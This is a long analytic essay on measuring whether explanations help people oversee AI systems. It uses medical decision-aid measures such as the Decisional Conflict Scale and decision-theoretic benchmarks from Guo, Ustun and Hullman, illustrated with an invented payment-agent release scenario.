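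Medicine offers less guidance on acting for others. Its nearest equivalent to an overseer is a relative who decides for a patient too ill to choose. Fagerlin and colleagues list as an open question whether values exercises help these relatives. One small trial in Witteman and colleagues' review involved 60 women over 70, each paired with a relative or friend who might one day have to decide about life-sustaining treatment for her. Whether discussing values brought the pairs closer to agreement depended on which statistic the researchers used.

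When others set the goals, values concordance depends partly on whether overseers know what those goals are. The company can ask overseers what priorities its policy sets for releases and score the answers as right or wrong. An overseer who thinks the policy gives speed a weight of 0.7 has misunderstood the job, while one who knows the policy but approves the rule anyway has a different problem. It is still useful to record the overseer's own weights, mainly because a gap between them and the policy shows where an explanation could most easily mislead that person.

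Sometimes the overseer is right to depart from the goals. When Chan's participants learned that the AI had penalised borrowers for their race or gender, they were more likely to override its profit-maximising advice. If the lender's profits are the only measure, those overrides count as failures of concordance, and an explanation that hid the discrimination would have scored better. A company that measures fit this way should at least let overseers record their reasons for departing from its goals, and have someone outside the team that set the goals read those reasons before it counts the decision as a mistake.

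## Is an overseer who feels less conflicted better off?

An overseer can know the facts about the retry rule and choose the option that best fits the company's goals, yet still feel torn. Another can feel sure after reading three confident sentences. Medical researchers measure how conflicted people feel with the Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor introduced in *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995). Sepucha and colleagues found that 47 of 86 trials of decision aids used it, while nine used the next most common measure of the decision-making process. Researchers often count a lower score as a success.

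### Sixteen statements

People say which option they prefer, then how much they agree with 16 statements about the decision. In O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993, updated 2010), each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". Multiplying the average by 25 gives a total from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extremely high conflict). The same calculation gives a score for each of five subscales.

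Suppose an overseer reads the longer explanation of the retry rule, leans towards the staged rollout, and fills in the scale.

| Subscale | One of its statements, paraphrased | Overseer's answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | I know what is good about each option | 1, 1, 0 | 16.7 |
| Values clarity | I know whether the benefits or the risks matter more to me | 1, 1, 2 | 33.3 |
| Support | Nobody is pushing me towards a choice | 1, 2, 1 | 33.3 |
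| Uncertainty | I find this an easy choice | 2, 3, 3 | 66.7 |
| Effective decision | I don't expect to change my mind | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 43.8 |
| **Whole scale** | | 25 points in total | **39.1** |

O'Connor associates scores below 25 with carrying out a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about carrying it out. Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement scores 25, and 37.5 is halfway between that and the score for answering every statement neutrally. With a score of 39.1, this overseer would count as conflicted.

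None of the statements tests a fact. Even the Informed subscale only records whether people think they know the options, benefits and risks. The Effective decision subscale includes a statement about being satisfied with the decision. O'Connor labels the subscale's two ends "good decision" and "bad decision", although the score depends entirely on the person's own opinion. So part of the scale is a satisfaction rating, with the same weaknesses as other ratings.

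### What high scores predict

O'Connor first tested the scale on 909 people who were deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening. It distinguished people who had accepted or refused the vaccine from those who had put off deciding. It was much worse at identifying people who knew the facts. The correlation between conflict and scores on a knowledge test was only −0.16, so conflict accounted for less than 3% of the variation in those scores.

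In the manual, O'Connor reports that for every unit increase in conflict on the scale, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds and 23 times more likely to delay. The figures come from Sun (2005), *Predicting downstream effects of high decisional conflict*, a master's thesis that combined individual patients' data from ten trials. A unit is presumably one point on an older 1-to-5 version of the scoring, or 25 points out of 100.

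| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a decision to leave things as they were | 59.4 | 4.1 to 861 |
| Delaying the decision | 23.8 | 4.7 to 122 |
| Regretting the decision | 5.5 | 3.4 to 9.1 |
| Abandoning an active treatment | 3.4 | 1.4 to 8.0 |
| Lacking knowledge (Informed subscale only) | 3.1 | 1.6 to 6.1 |

The intervals are so wide that the largest figures indicate little beyond the direction of the effect. An odds ratio of 23.8 also doesn't mean that delay is 23.8 times as likely. If 10% of patients with low conflict delay, their odds of delaying are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by 23.8 gives a probability of about 73%, which is roughly seven times as high.

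O'Connor also cites research by Gattellari and Ward on men deciding about prostate cancer screening. Each unit of conflict made them 19% more likely to blame their doctor for a bad outcome, independently of their age and how much they knew.

Most conflicted patients still decide. In SURE, a four-question version of the scale, patients say whether they feel sure of the best choice, know the benefits and risks, are clear about which matter most, and have enough support. Any "no" indicates conflict. In one study of 1,474 patients who took SURE, 96% of those without conflict had chosen a treatment, compared with 66% of those with one "no" and 13 of the 20 who answered "no" to all four questions.

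These associations would be a good reason to lower conflict if delay and changes of mind were harmful. Delay can harm a patient with a fast-growing cancer. But the payment overseer has the option of holding the rule, and the staged rollout is designed to let people change their minds easily. An explanation that lowered conflict might make overseers approve sooner and stick to their approval, which a company should want only when the proposal is sound.

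### Hard choices should feel hard

Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, challenged the idea that a decision aid should reduce conflict. That goal assumes that conflict and uncertainty are bad for decisions, but thinking properly about the alternatives and what one wants can increase conflict. Someone who learns from a decision aid that a treatment has a serious drawback has good reason to find the choice harder, so the aid may have worked even if it leaves them more torn.

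Sometimes two options are about equally good for a patient. Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018) argue in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality* that a decision aid that honestly reports this will score badly on the Uncertainty subscale, because patients won't find the choice easy or feel sure of it. Developers who want good scores therefore have an incentive to make the answer seem clearer than it is, which they call "false clarity" bias.

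Kaltoft and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in 20 trials that reported all five subscales. In most, patients who used a decision aid were less uncertain than patients with usual care. In five trials they were more uncertain, and in three of those five they also felt better informed. The paper doesn't report whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, and its authors are promoting a rival measure of their own. But it is at least possible for a decision aid to leave patients feeling both better informed and more uncertain, and a total score would hide this.

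A newer trial, *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, may show the same thing. Patients' total conflict fell sharply after counselling, whether or not they also had a decision aid. After adjustment for other differences, those with the aid scored 6.5 points higher on uncertainty (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11.2). This evidence is weak because only 23 patients had the aid and the unadjusted difference was in the opposite direction.

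Defenders of the scale accept part of the criticism. In a comment on an article by Andrew Vickers that had revived the criticism, Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) agreed that people shouldn't avoid conflict when making rational decisions, but argued that conflict should be "a temporary state that eventually leads to certainty", through either the patient's careful thought or a doctor's clear recommendation. O'Connor's manual suggests another defence. She attributes some conflict to the difficulty of the decision itself and some to causes that people can fix, such as feeling uninformed or under pressure. Decision aids are meant to reduce the conflict that comes from these fixable causes.

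O'Connor's distinction is useful, but a total score doesn't separate the two parts. Dropping the three Uncertainty statements would lower the invented overseer's score from 39.1 to 32.7, below the threshold for delay. Misra-Hebert and Kattan's reply is less convincing for oversight. A clear recommendation from the payment agent could end an overseer's conflict without giving the overseer a better reason to approve. They are right that deliberation has to end, but the overseer can still be uncertain when it does. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, seem closer to the truth in treating measures such as conflict and regret as, at best, indicators of good judgement.

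An overseer can be very unsure whether the retry rule is faulty and still be quite sure that a staged rollout is the best way to find out. The Uncertainty subscale measures only uncertainty about the choice, so an honest account of the risks need not raise the score. The staged rollout was clearly best under the company's goals, so a well-informed overseer might find the decision fairly easy. Immediate approval was only slightly better than the alternatives under the sales department's priorities, so an overseer who applied those priorities and found the choice easy would probably have missed something.

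### Conflict and knowledge together

A one-sided explanation can lower conflict on several subscales at once. The confident version of the retry rule mentions only one option, so the reader has nothing to compare it with. The longer version gives three options, an error rate and an untested case, any of which could make a reader less comfortable. Sepucha and colleagues cite research by Politi and others on this effect in medicine, where telling patients about uncertainty can make them less satisfied with the decision. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the opposite danger with medical AI, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the system.

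A conflict score alone can't distinguish reassurance from understanding, but combining it with a knowledge test can. The table gives invented results for 200 overseers, half of whom saw each of the two explanations. "High knowledge" means passing the six-question test, including the question about what the agent never tested.

| Conflict | Knowledge | What it suggests about the explanation | Confident version | Longer version |
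|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | It conveyed the important facts and made the choice clear | 15 | 40 |
| High | High | It conveyed the facts, but the choice is close or something else is missing | 10 | 35 |
| High | Low | It failed to inform, but left the overseer aware of a problem | 15 | 15 |
| Low | Low | It reassured the overseer without informing them | 60 | 10 |

Of the confident version's 100 readers, 75 have low conflict, compared with 50 of the longer version's 100. A company that measured only conflict would choose the confident version. But 60 of the confident version's 75 low-conflict readers don't know the main reason for caution, compared with 10 of the longer version's 50.

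Overseers who feel little conflict and know little are the most worrying because nothing prompts them to ask for help. The explanation doesn't always cause their confidence, since some people are sure of themselves before they read anything. Comparing overseers who read the explanation with overseers who saw only the proposal would show how much false confidence the explanation added.

An overseer who scores high on conflict and low on knowledge is in a safer position than one might expect from those scores. This person will probably hold the rule or question the payments team, which protects customers if the rule is faulty but wastes a day or more if it is sound. The explanation has still failed, and a better one might have avoided the delay.

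When an overseer's knowledge and conflict are both high, the subscales help identify the source of the conflict. A poor score for Values clarity might mean the company hasn't said how it weighs lost payments against double charges. A poor score for Support might mean the overseer has nobody to consult, or feels that a deadline is pushing them to approve. If only the Uncertainty score is poor, the decision may be close, and rewriting the explanation to make the overseer feel better would be a mistake.

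Low conflict with high knowledge is the most encouraging combination, but an overseer with both can still approve a release that goes against the company's goals.

### Why felt and tested knowledge need separate scores

In the SURE study, patients who had been referred to a video decision aid answered the four questions, and 98% of the 292 with knee arthritis said they knew the benefits and risks of each option. Patients with a decision aid in the hip and knee trial averaged only 68% on factual questions. These were different patients, but researchers can't identify who has understood by asking a question that nearly everyone answers "yes".

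Feeling informed is still related to being informed. Sun found that patients who felt uninformed were more likely to lack knowledge, but concluded that feeling informed didn't guarantee knowledge and that clinicians should check with follow-up questions. Cochrane found that decision aids make patients feel less uninformed, so this is good news mainly because the patients' tested knowledge rose too.

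Researchers can easily blur the distinction between feeling informed and being informed when they report results. *A culturally and linguistically tailored web-based decision aid for dementia care decision-making* describes a tool for Chinese American families and reports that "knowledge of care options" rose from 57.8% to 93.8%. That figure appears among the results on decisional conflict, so it seems to be the share of caregivers who said they knew their options, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a test result. The study also had no comparison group.

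Combining knowledge and conflict into one score is no better. Suppose a company averages each overseer's knowledge score with 100 minus their conflict score. The invented overseer who scored 39.1 for conflict gets five of the six questions about the retry rule right, for a combined score of 72.1. A colleague with a conflict score of 5 gets only three right, for a combined score of 72.5. The company would rank the less informed overseer slightly higher because that person feels less conflicted.

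Company reports on explanations also shouldn't use the medical thresholds as targets. In *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, patients' average conflict score fell from 37.5 to 20.1, which the paper presents as a move from uncertainty to being ready to act. That reasonably describes how patients felt, but nobody has shown that the threshold of 25 separates good decisions from bad ones, or that it has any meaning for overseers.

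Studies should also report when they measured conflict. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most of the studies it reviewed didn't state when in the decision they had done so, which makes the scores hard to interpret. An overseer who feels torn while comparing the options may be thinking carefully, but one who still feels torn a week after approving the rule may have been talked into it.

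### Regret

Researchers sometimes also measure regret after a decision, but regret depends partly on luck. *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment* (Selby, Aquina and Pawlik, 2020) discusses a woman who chose a mastectomy to avoid radiotherapy and later wished she had kept her breast. Her regret doesn't show that she or her doctors decided badly. Average regret is fairly low, at 16.5 on a 100-point scale in *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*, a review of 59 studies. Patients whose physical health suffered or who had higher decisional conflict tended to report more regret.

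Some of the link between conflict and regret may come from asking about both at the same time. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, a study of cancer patients with devices for delivering drugs into a vein, measured both after doctors had fitted the device. The paper acknowledges that lingering conflict and regret may be partly the same thing. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence. It followed 258 Canadian patients and measured regret two weeks after the consultation. Patients who had felt conflicted were more likely to have regrets.

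Regret would be just as unreliable for overseers, because an overseer who approves the retry rule by reflex has no reason to regret it if nothing goes wrong.

### Has anyone used the scale with AI?

Few AI studies have used the Decisional Conflict Scale, and apparently none has used it with people overseeing an AI system. The closest is a small trial reported in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, to help cancer survivors decide whether to have a genetic test. Of about 30 participants, some used the chatbot and the rest got a letter that explained their eligibility and recommended an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

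Tundealao and colleagues expected people who got only the letter to have worse decision-making outcomes. But lower conflict alone wouldn't show that the chatbot had taught people much about the test. It might only have reassured them, or it might have given them support they lacked, which would be a benefit. The trial was too small to settle these questions. Its chatbot was also explaining a medical test to patients, not defending its own proposal to someone who could reject it.

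The statements would also need rewording for overseers. The scale refers to the risks that matter most "to me", but the payment overseer needs to know which matter most to the company and its customers. People who decide for others may feel unsure even when they are well prepared. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* cites a study of relatives making decisions for patients in intensive care, who scored higher on uncertainty than on any other subscale. But patients deciding for themselves often show the same pattern, so responsibility for someone else may not be the cause.

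## How is the worth of an explanation calculated from decisions?

Knowledge tests, values concordance and decisional conflict can each show that an explanation changed something about an overseer, but not how much better or worse the decisions became. To measure that, a company has to put a value on each decision and compare the average value with and without the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) sets out how to do this with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

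### A price for each decision

The method begins with an exact description of the decision:

- the actions open to the decision-maker;
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown at the time;
- a utility, which is a score for each combination of action and state;
- a prior, which is the chance of each state before anyone looks at the case;
- a signal, which is everything the decision-maker gets to see.

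For the invented payment system, leave out the staged rollout, so that the overseer can only approve or hold. The state is whether the proposal is sound or faulty, and the prior is one faulty proposal in five. Suppose the company sets these utilities:

| | Sound proposal (80 in 100) | Faulty proposal (20 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | −3 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Approving everything earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per proposal. Holding everything earns nothing, so someone who knew only the prior should approve everything. Someone who always knew which proposals were faulty would earn 0.8.

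The utilities also determine how likely a fault must seem before an overseer should hold a proposal. If the chance of a fault is p, approving has an average utility of (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, which is positive only when p is below 25%.

### The best that anyone could do

Perfect knowledge is an unfair target, because some faults leave no trace that an overseer could find in advance. Guo, Ustun and Hullman instead use the performance of an ideal decision-maker as their benchmark. This imaginary person sees the same signal as the overseer, knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. For a signal V, the benchmark is

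R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) × maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

The inner sum is the expected utility of action a after seeing signal v. The ideal decision-maker takes the best action for each signal, and the outer sum averages over all the signals they might see.

Suppose the only useful clue in the payment system is the test record, which shows a gap in testing for 18 of the 20 faulty proposals and 16 of the 80 sound ones. When there is a gap, the chance of a fault is 18 in 34, or 53%, so the ideal decision-maker holds the proposal. Without a gap, the chance is 2 in 66, or 3%, so they approve it. Over 100 proposals, they gain 64 points from the sound ones they approve and lose 6 on the two faults they couldn't have spotted, an average of 0.58 points per proposal.

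The baseline, the best anyone could do without the signal, is 0.2 here. The difference of 0.38 is the value of the information in the test record.

This benchmark scores a decision as a bet, as medical researchers do. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) likewise argue that researchers should compare people's decisions in experiments with the best response to what they were shown.

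### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Suppose the company adds a display that highlights any gap in the test record in red. The ideal decision-maker has read the record and already puts the chance of a fault at 53%. The highlight appears in the same 34 cases, so it doesn't change that estimate, and the best action is still to hold.

An explanation computed only from the inputs and the AI's prediction adds no information about the true state for someone who already has both. Call the inputs x, the prediction ŷ, the explanation z and the true state s. Once x and ŷ are fixed, z is the same whatever s is, so seeing z doesn't change the probability of any state, and p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. By the same argument, the AI's prediction is redundant for an ideal decision-maker who has everything the model used.

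The upper limit on performance therefore depends on the task, not on the explanation, as Hullman stresses in her essay *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. No heatmap or better-written paragraph can raise the limit of 0.58. If the limit is barely above the baseline, the task is a poor test of explanations, because even a perfect explanation would make little difference.

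This result holds only when the explanation adds no information to the inputs, and an AI agent's explanation can add some. If the payment agent runs a new simulation and reports that a late confirmation led to a second payment, even an ideal reader could learn from the report, because that observation wasn't in the inputs. The same applies if the agent has read files that the overseer can't open. Overseers can also know things the agent doesn't, such as a bank's maintenance plans. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest that when researchers can't list what people know privately, they add people's unaided decisions to the inputs and check whether the ideal decision-maker then does better.

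Otherwise, explanations have value only because people do not make ideal decisions. Hullman and colleagues divide the shortfall into four losses. The examples and remedies in this table are extrapolations to the payment system.

| Where the loss occurs | Example | What an explanation could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The overseer thinks one proposal in 50 is faulty | The agent's track record |
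| Reading the signal | The overseer never opens the test record | The gap, shown beside the proposal |
| Updating | The overseer sees the gap but puts the chance of a fault at only 10% | How often such gaps have meant a fault |
| Choosing | The overseer puts the chance at 40% and approves anyway | The cost of each kind of mistake |

An explanation that fixes one loss may not help with another. Someone who doesn't know how often the AI is right or what a faulty proposal looks like can't interpret a highlighted gap. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, such a person needs an explanation that gives direct information about the state, such as the chance that the AI is right.

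### When approval rises and decisions get worse

Now suppose that the company tries out a new explanation. The overseers' decisions change as follows:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 85% | 95% |
| Faulty proposals approved | 40% | 80% |
| All proposals approved | 76% | 92% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Average utility | 0.44 | 0.28 |

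Out of 100 proposals, overseers approve 16 more when they see the explanation. Eight of these are sound and eight are faulty, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. But approving the sound ones gains 8 points and approving the faulty ones loses 24, so average utility falls by 0.16. This leaves the overseers doing only slightly better than if they approved everything.

A company would see the explanation as a success if it tracked approval, but would see no change if it tracked accuracy. Whether the explanation raises average utility depends on the penalty for a faulty release and the share of proposals that are faulty. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 3, the explanation would make no difference, and if it were less than 1, the explanation would help. With the original point values and the same approval rates, it would help if fewer than about one proposal in 13 were faulty.

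Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities that put such a result in context.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | How much an ideal decision-maker gains from the inputs | 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38 |
| Human-complementary value | How much of the available information people's unaided decisions fail to capture | 0.58 − 0.44 = 0.14 |
| Behavioural value | How much people's decisions actually improve when they see the explanation | 0.28 − 0.44 = −0.16 |

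For the human-complementary value, researchers calculate what an ideal decision-maker could score if it saw only what people decided without the explanation. In this example, 11% of the proposals that people approved were faulty, compared with half of those they held, so the ideal decision-maker would copy their decisions and score 0.44. If people consistently approved the faulty proposals and held the sound ones, their decisions would be terrible but still highly informative, because an ideal decision-maker could reverse them.

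A company can estimate the theoretical value from past proposals. It can estimate the human-complementary value from a pilot in which people decide without an explanation. Only the behavioural value requires a trial of the explanation itself, ideally with random assignment. If the theoretical or human-complementary value is close to zero, the trial may not be worth running.

The theoretical value also splits into the part someone could get from the explanation alone and the part they would still need the inputs for. If the agent's confident explanation has the same wording for every proposal, it contributes nothing by itself, and all of the 0.38 has to come from the test record. An explanation that always mentioned a gap when there was one would contribute the full 0.38. Neither figure guarantees how people will respond.

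Guo, Ustun and Hullman illustrate this with the decision whether to perform a biopsy after a chest X-ray. They scored a biopsy as 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy as 0.5. Ideal use of the patient's information was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They compared four explanation methods. Two score how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction, and two show a similar past case. The past cases were more informative on their own, but all four methods fell well short of 0.12, so a doctor would still need to study the X-ray.

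### Discrimination and leniency

Average utility depends on both how well overseers tell what they should approve from what they should reject (their discrimination) and how readily they approve. A company might want to fix these separately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures each one separately.

Suppose every proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. These amounts follow a bell curve for sound proposals and another of the same width for faulty ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime (d′). A d′ of 0 means that faulty proposals arouse no more suspicion than sound ones. The overseer approves a proposal whenever suspicion is below some threshold t.

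Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With the centre of the sound curve at 0, the overseer approves a share Φ(t) of sound proposals and Φ(t − d′) of faulty ones. Reversing Φ turns the approval rates back into positions on the curves:

- Without the explanation, t = Φ⁻¹(0.85) = 1.04 and t − d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ = 1.04 + 0.25 = 1.29.
- With the explanation, t = Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64 and t − d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.84, so d′ = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80.

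The overseers became more lenient, with their threshold rising from 1.04 to 1.64, and worse at telling sound proposals from faulty ones. Leniency alone would have done less damage. If their d′ had stayed at 1.29 while they relaxed enough to approve 95% of sound proposals, they would have approved about 64% of faulty ones instead of 80%.

The best threshold depends on the odds and the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives a formula for it. With the payment company's figures, an overseer should hold a proposal when their level of suspicion is at least (0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 3) = 1.33 times as likely to come from a faulty proposal as from a sound one. Without the explanation, the overseers were close to the best result their discrimination allowed. With the explanation, their d′ was 0.80, and even the best threshold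 would earn only about 0.33. So roughly 0.11 of the 0.16 loss comes from poorer discrimination and 0.05 from being too lenient. Reminding people what a faulty release costs might recover the 0.05, but recovering the rest would require a different explanation.

Leniency can also change without any clear change in discrimination. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of words contained a given theme, with various kinds of AI help or none. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, but neither their accuracy nor their d′ differed significantly from that of people without AI. Knowing more about the task improved people's discrimination but didn't prevent the shift in leniency.

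The bell curves are an assumption, and d′ is hard to estimate when faults are rare. If an overseer catches all five faulty proposals in a test, the formula gives an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

### Fake hotel reviews and real beer reviews

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied their method to two earlier experiments. They used accuracy as the utility, so a behavioural value of 0.10 means ten more correct answers in every 100.

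| Explanation | Behavioural value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Is this hotel review genuine or fake?** | | |
| Heatmap of the words that mattered most to the AI | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Heatmap of randomly chosen words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| **Is this beer review positive or negative?** | | |
| Words supporting the AI's answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
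| Words supporting each possible answer | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| One or the other, depending on the case | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Words chosen by an expert | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The hotel reviews come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). People working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy to 62%, and adding the heatmap raised it to 72.5%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that people's decisions without the explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

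But a heatmap of random words still improved accuracy by 0.07, even though it contains no useful information about a review. Presumably, it made people more likely to follow the AI. Lai and Tan found that people followed the AI's answer 73% of the time with random highlights and 79% with real ones. Anyone who had always followed it would have been right far more often than the participants were. People followed the AI more even when they were told it was only about 50% accurate than when they were told nothing about its accuracy.

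So behavioural value shows that decisions improved, but not that anyone understood more. The same persuasion could do harm with a less accurate AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection theory and finds that a tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate. A company could estimate how much of a gain is due to persuasion by including a meaningless explanation in its trial. For the hotel reviews, the real heatmap's advantage over the random one was only about 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlap.

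In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept its answers whether they were right or wrong, so the benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. The behavioural values for a set of book reviews were also close to zero, at 0.00 or 0.01. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that the explanations mostly contained little that people's own decisions hadn't already captured, and argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they knew the result when they made the argument. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence from a new experiment. It tested an explanation designed to highlight what people tend to miss, and adding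 this to a standard explanation reduced errors more than the standard one did alone.

The benchmark used in the reanalyses also has a weakness. Nearly every review is unique, so a program that memorised the reviews and their labels would look like an ideal decision-maker. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and calculated the benchmark from the groups. But the original participants had read the full reviews, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman acknowledge that people who see more detail than the groups contain could in principle beat such a benchmark.

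By using accuracy as the utility, they also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. This is reasonable for beer reviews, but in the payment system it would give the harmful explanation a behavioural value of zero.

### A language model as the judge

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also tried their method on an alignment audit, in which an investigator looks for hidden problems in an AI model. They trained two small language models, one on toxic internet comments and one on harmless comments. The judge saw a text and one model's continuation of it, then decided whether that model had learned from toxic comments. Each explanation listed one to five features with a short description of each. Features are patterns in the model's internal activity, which a tool called a sparse autoencoder had identified.

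| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural value | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For an ideal decision-maker, the explanations became more informative as features were added, up to the third, and then levelled off. The judge kept improving with the fourth and fifth features but remained well below the benchmark. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that the judge wasn't extracting all the available information, and suggest training as one remedy.

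However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human judges. It had also written the feature descriptions, so it may have found them easier to use than a person would. Its instructions asked whether the audited model was "toxic/harmful", but the researchers scored the judge's answers by what the audited model had been trained on. They didn't tell the judge how often to expect a toxic model or how they would score mistakes. By the standard that Hullman and colleagues set for experiments with people, this makes it hard to say how much of the shortfall came from poor use of the explanations. The audit shows that researchers can calculate these quantities for a safety task, but it is not evidence about human overseers.

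### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for a simpler rule, that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly check whether the route crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that made an AI call a film review positive doesn't allow a similar check, because the rest of the review might be scathing.

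Fok and Weld want people and AI together to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. They listed 29 combinations of a task and an explanation from earlier research. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

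Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the rule, arguing that verifiability matches usefulness only when the explanation directly reveals the true state, and that explanations can also help people make better use of other information. For example, a general warning that a model is unreliable doesn't help anyone verify a particular answer, but it can prompt people to rely on what they already know. In the payment system, an overseer might learn that half of this agent's past proposals involving slow banks were faulty. This doesn't show whether the retry rule is faulty, but it raises the chance of a fault above 25%, so the overseer should hold the rule.

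Guo, Ustun and Hullman seem to be right that verification isn't logically necessary, but their reanalysis doesn't refute Fok and Weld, because the two papers define success differently. The heatmaps of hotel reviews had a behavioural value of 0.10 even though they didn't let people verify anything. But the people who used them were right 72.5% of the time, well below the AI's 87%, so Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure. Fok and Weld also accept that verifiability is a matter of degree and that an explanation can help by making checks easier, which makes their rule more sensible but harder to test.

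Fok and Weld's rule is still useful design advice for overseers. Like the route through the maze, a simulation that produces a double payment is easy to check, because an engineer can rerun it in minutes and confirm the fault. Confirming that a change is sound usually takes longer. An explanation that is easy to verify also won't help overseers who treat it as a reason not to check. Rollwagen and colleagues suspected that their brief explanations of nurse schedules partly replaced people's own checks.

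The two sides agree that researchers shouldn't judge reliance by whether the AI happened to be right. Even perfect reliance, defined this way, is a poor guide to how good the final decisions are. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right and otherwise answer for themselves, so by the usual definition both rely on it almost perfectly. But Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI's help they reach 82% and 55%.

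### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The calculations require a true state that researchers can eventually establish and a utility that everyone accepts. Oversight often lacks one or both. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a company that sells an AI system for choosing job candidates and defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at the employer has to accept that definition. Until someone settles this, researchers can't say whether overriding the system was a mistake.

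People also need to know the utility before anyone can fairly say they decided badly. A payment overseer who believed that both kinds of mistake were equally bad would be right to approve a proposal with a 40% chance of a fault. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help and found that their framework applied to the tasks in 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one version of the experiment. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. Such studies can still show that an explanation changed people's decisions, but not that people used it badly.

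If only the utility is in doubt, researchers can repeat the calculation for many utilities. In a decision with two states and two actions, they only need to vary the threshold, which is the probability at which the best action changes. For the payment company, it is 25%. A doctor might use a different threshold for a younger patient than for an older one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show that if one explanation is at least as informative as another at every threshold, an ideal decision-maker would never do worse with the first, whatever the utility.

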